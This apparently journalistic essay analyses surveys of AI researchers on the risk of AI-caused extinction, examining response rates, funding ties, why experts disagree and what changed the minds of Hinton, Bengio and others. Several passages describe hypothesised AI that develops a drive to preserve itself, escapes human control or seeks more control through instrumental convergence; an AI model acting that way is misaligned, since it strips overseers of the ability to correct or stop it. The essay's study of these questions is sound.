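About half of those who replied to the 2023 survey put the risk at 5% or more. Only 15% replied, so only seven or eight in every hundred people contacted are known to hold this view. Extending the result to half of all AI researchers requires assuming that those who did not reply think much like those who did.

Grace defends that assumption in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. About 95% of people who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit because of the questions on extinction. Only about a tenth said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among people who had thought little or not at all about the subject, the median answer was still 5%.

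This is good evidence that worried activists did not produce the result by filling in the survey in large numbers. But it raises a different doubt, because a person who has barely thought about extinction and answers 5% may be politely saying "unlikely, but who knows?" In reply to a related criticism, Grace argues that someone who believed the chance was one in a million would enter 0% or 1%. But she also cites a study in which college graduates gave estimates almost a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as death by lightning. AI researchers are more used to numbers, and nobody has repeated the test on them.

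Some people declined to take part in the 2023 survey because of its questions, including Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. Half of the respondents did get questions about misinformation, inequality and other everyday harms before any mention of extinction, and 86% thought false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. Dietterich's complaint still has some force, because the people who wrote the survey chose to ask about extinction in three separate versions.

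The people who ran the surveys had views of their own. Bostrom was the best-known academic advocate, and AI Impacts has close ties to the advocates' network. Open Philanthropy paid for the 2023 survey. Grace argues that she had no reason to please funders because money for this work was easy to find, and that much of the money went on payments to reduce bias. She also published both the lower and the higher figures. A more likely problem than biased surveyors is that advocates and reporters repeat whichever figure suits them. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 it was still promising to publish the results.

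### Why experts disagree

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field, a researcher on a Cambridge fellowship in AI safety, tried to find out why experts disagree. "P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and 111 of them (about 10%) completed at least part of his survey. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety.

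Field found two sets of beliefs that tended to go together. People with the first outlook saw AI as a controllable tool. They thought future systems would have no goals of their own, people could always switch off a system that misbehaved, and others exaggerated the catastrophic risks. People with the second outlook saw AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. Holden Karnofsky and Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued about the same difference in 2012. The correlations do not show that experts belong to two separate camps, since many could be somewhere in between. Despite these differences, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% thought such risks were generally overstated.

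Field also asked how well people knew four terms from AI safety. "Instrumental convergence" is central to the advocates' case, but only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. People who knew it better were less likely to call the risks overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for only about 5% of the variation in their answers.

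Knowledge may cause worry. Field leans towards this explanation, suggesting that some scepticism comes from not having read the arguments. If so, advocates could win over many researchers by teaching them. Or people who are already worried may learn the vocabulary because of it. Grace and colleagues raised the same possibility about their own survey, in which people who had thought a lot about the subject gave a median of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it. A researcher's job could also explain both the knowledge and the worry. Safety researchers learn these terms in training, and most of those in Field's sample came from the fellowship that paid for his study. Around ten safety researchers among 111 people could produce much of a weak correlation.

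A sceptic could use the same data to reverse Field's argument and say that worry comes from ignorance of how AI works, since the most worried participants knew slightly less about conventional machine learning. Neither argument is convincing without a study that tracks whether people's views change as they learn.

Field also ran a small experiment on whether reading a text changed participants' views. He randomly assigned each participant one of four texts: a short statement of the alignment problem by Russell, an older warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a dramatic account of near-term AI by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a Wired article that did not mention extinction. Participants rated the same nine statements before and after reading. Their ratings moved slightly towards concern, but the change was not statistically significant.

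This counts a little against the idea that researchers would worry if they knew the arguments. But only 87 people reached that stage, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Reading one short passage is also a poor substitute for months of study. The self-described experts whom Kestin and Soares surveyed at Harvard did not become more worried either, though some may already have known the arguments well. A better test would be to pay a few hundred randomly chosen researchers to take a proper course on the arguments for and against, and ask for their views a year later.

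### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

According to AI Impacts, O'Donovan and colleagues' 2025 survey of AI researchers was 53% larger than AI Impacts' own 2023 survey, but only 4% of those invited replied. O'Donovan and colleagues concluded that the "loud voices of a few powerful people" were drowning out a wide range of opinion (Tech Brew, 2025). They also found more uncertainty among the researchers closest to the technology.

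*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found no consensus among 272 experts, who each chose from 24 types of AI risk the three that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks was the most common choice, picked by 26.8% of the experts, followed by concentration of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). If the experts had chosen at random, each risk would have got 12.5%.

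In the newest survey, conducted between 1 and 9 October 2026, after the summer's break-ins, the technology publication Cybernews polled only 103 people who had written or contributed to AI papers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30% thought it very plausible, 33% somewhat plausible and 8% not at all plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Almost 40% wanted companies to slow development of the most advanced AI. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which appears to describe the same poll, reports that more than half wanted to slow or stop it.

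Those figures suggest more concern than in 2023, when only 35% preferred slower progress. But the questions were different, and even a random sample of 103 people could be off by ten points. "Plausible" is a much weaker word than "likely", and a "major risk" need not mean extinction. Nearly half of the same respondents expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, while 10% expected an extremely bad effect. About six thought superintelligence already existed, so the respondents can't all have understood the term in the same way.

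### What changed experts' minds

Averages can hide people who changed their minds in opposite directions. Several famous researchers have explained how they came to worry about AI, and most of them say new AI systems were the main reason.

Geoffrey Hinton's is the best-known change of mind, though it was mostly about timing. When The New Yorker profiled Bostrom in 2015, Hinton was already pessimistic about how governments would use advanced AI, but did not expect it before 2070. In May 2023, on leaving Google, he said he no longer thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. He had been impressed that language models held far more knowledge than any person with far fewer connections than a brain, and he noted that copies of a model can share whatever each one learns. In December 2024 he put the chance of extinction within 30 years at 10% to 20%. By September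 2026 he was calling 10% within a single decade "not an unreasonable estimate", while adding that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

Yoshua Bengio doubted in 2015 that an intelligence explosion would ever happen. He says he came across the arguments about AI risk years before 2023, including in Russell's book *Human Compatible*, but did not take them to heart until he used ChatGPT. "We thought AI would happen in decades or centuries," he said in a talk quoted by International Business Times, "but it might be just in a few years." Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist who had long dismissed such predictions, also changed his mind in 2023, citing the speed of progress. Bart Selman gave a similar explanation in 2015, when he attributed researchers' growing concern to earlier advances.

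But people are not always good judges of what persuaded them. A chatbot can show that AI is improving quickly, but not that a more capable one would try to escape human control. When Hinton explained the danger in 2023, he said that a system able to set its own subgoals would soon find that gaining more control helped with almost everything. Advocates had been writing about this idea, called instrumental convergence, for years, though Hinton could have thought of it himself. Bengio's case is clearer, because he had read the argument first and found it urgent only when the systems improved. Russell helped write a public warning in 2014, when no chatbot was very capable, so argument probably did more to persuade him.

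The statements of autumn 2026 also point to progress. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI irreversibly "in the very near term". Christiano had worked on this danger for a decade, so only his belief that it was near was new. The views of Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, are more interesting because he did not come from the advocates' institutes. In *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026), he calls racing ahead at all costs "absurd" once a person has understood the stakes, but he does not say what led him to understand them.

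### Experts who remain unconvinced

Many experts have seen the same progress and are not worried. The best known is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for their work on neural networks. All three understand neural networks as well as anyone, so differences in technical knowledge can hardly explain their disagreement. LeCun expects language models to reach a dead end and thinks engineers can design safer machines, while Hinton and Bengio doubt that anyone yet knows how to control future AI systems.

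Some of Field's respondents objected to advocates' arguments. One complained that Aschenbrenner had simply extended a line on a graph, and said that anyone who could predict the future that way would be rich from the stock market. Another thought the pressing danger was unethical companies, not an evil AI. The first objection has weakened as AI has kept improving, though the trend could still stop. The second is compatible with the advocates' case, since a reckless company could also lose control of its AI.

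The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the chance that AI would cause extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that the highest estimates, between 60% and 80%, came from three professors of mathematics at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg. Mathematicians' expertise on this question is debatable, but no more so than that of engineers who improve image recognition. Other respondents thought the evidence for a catastrophe was very weak, and a third group said too little was known to give a figure.
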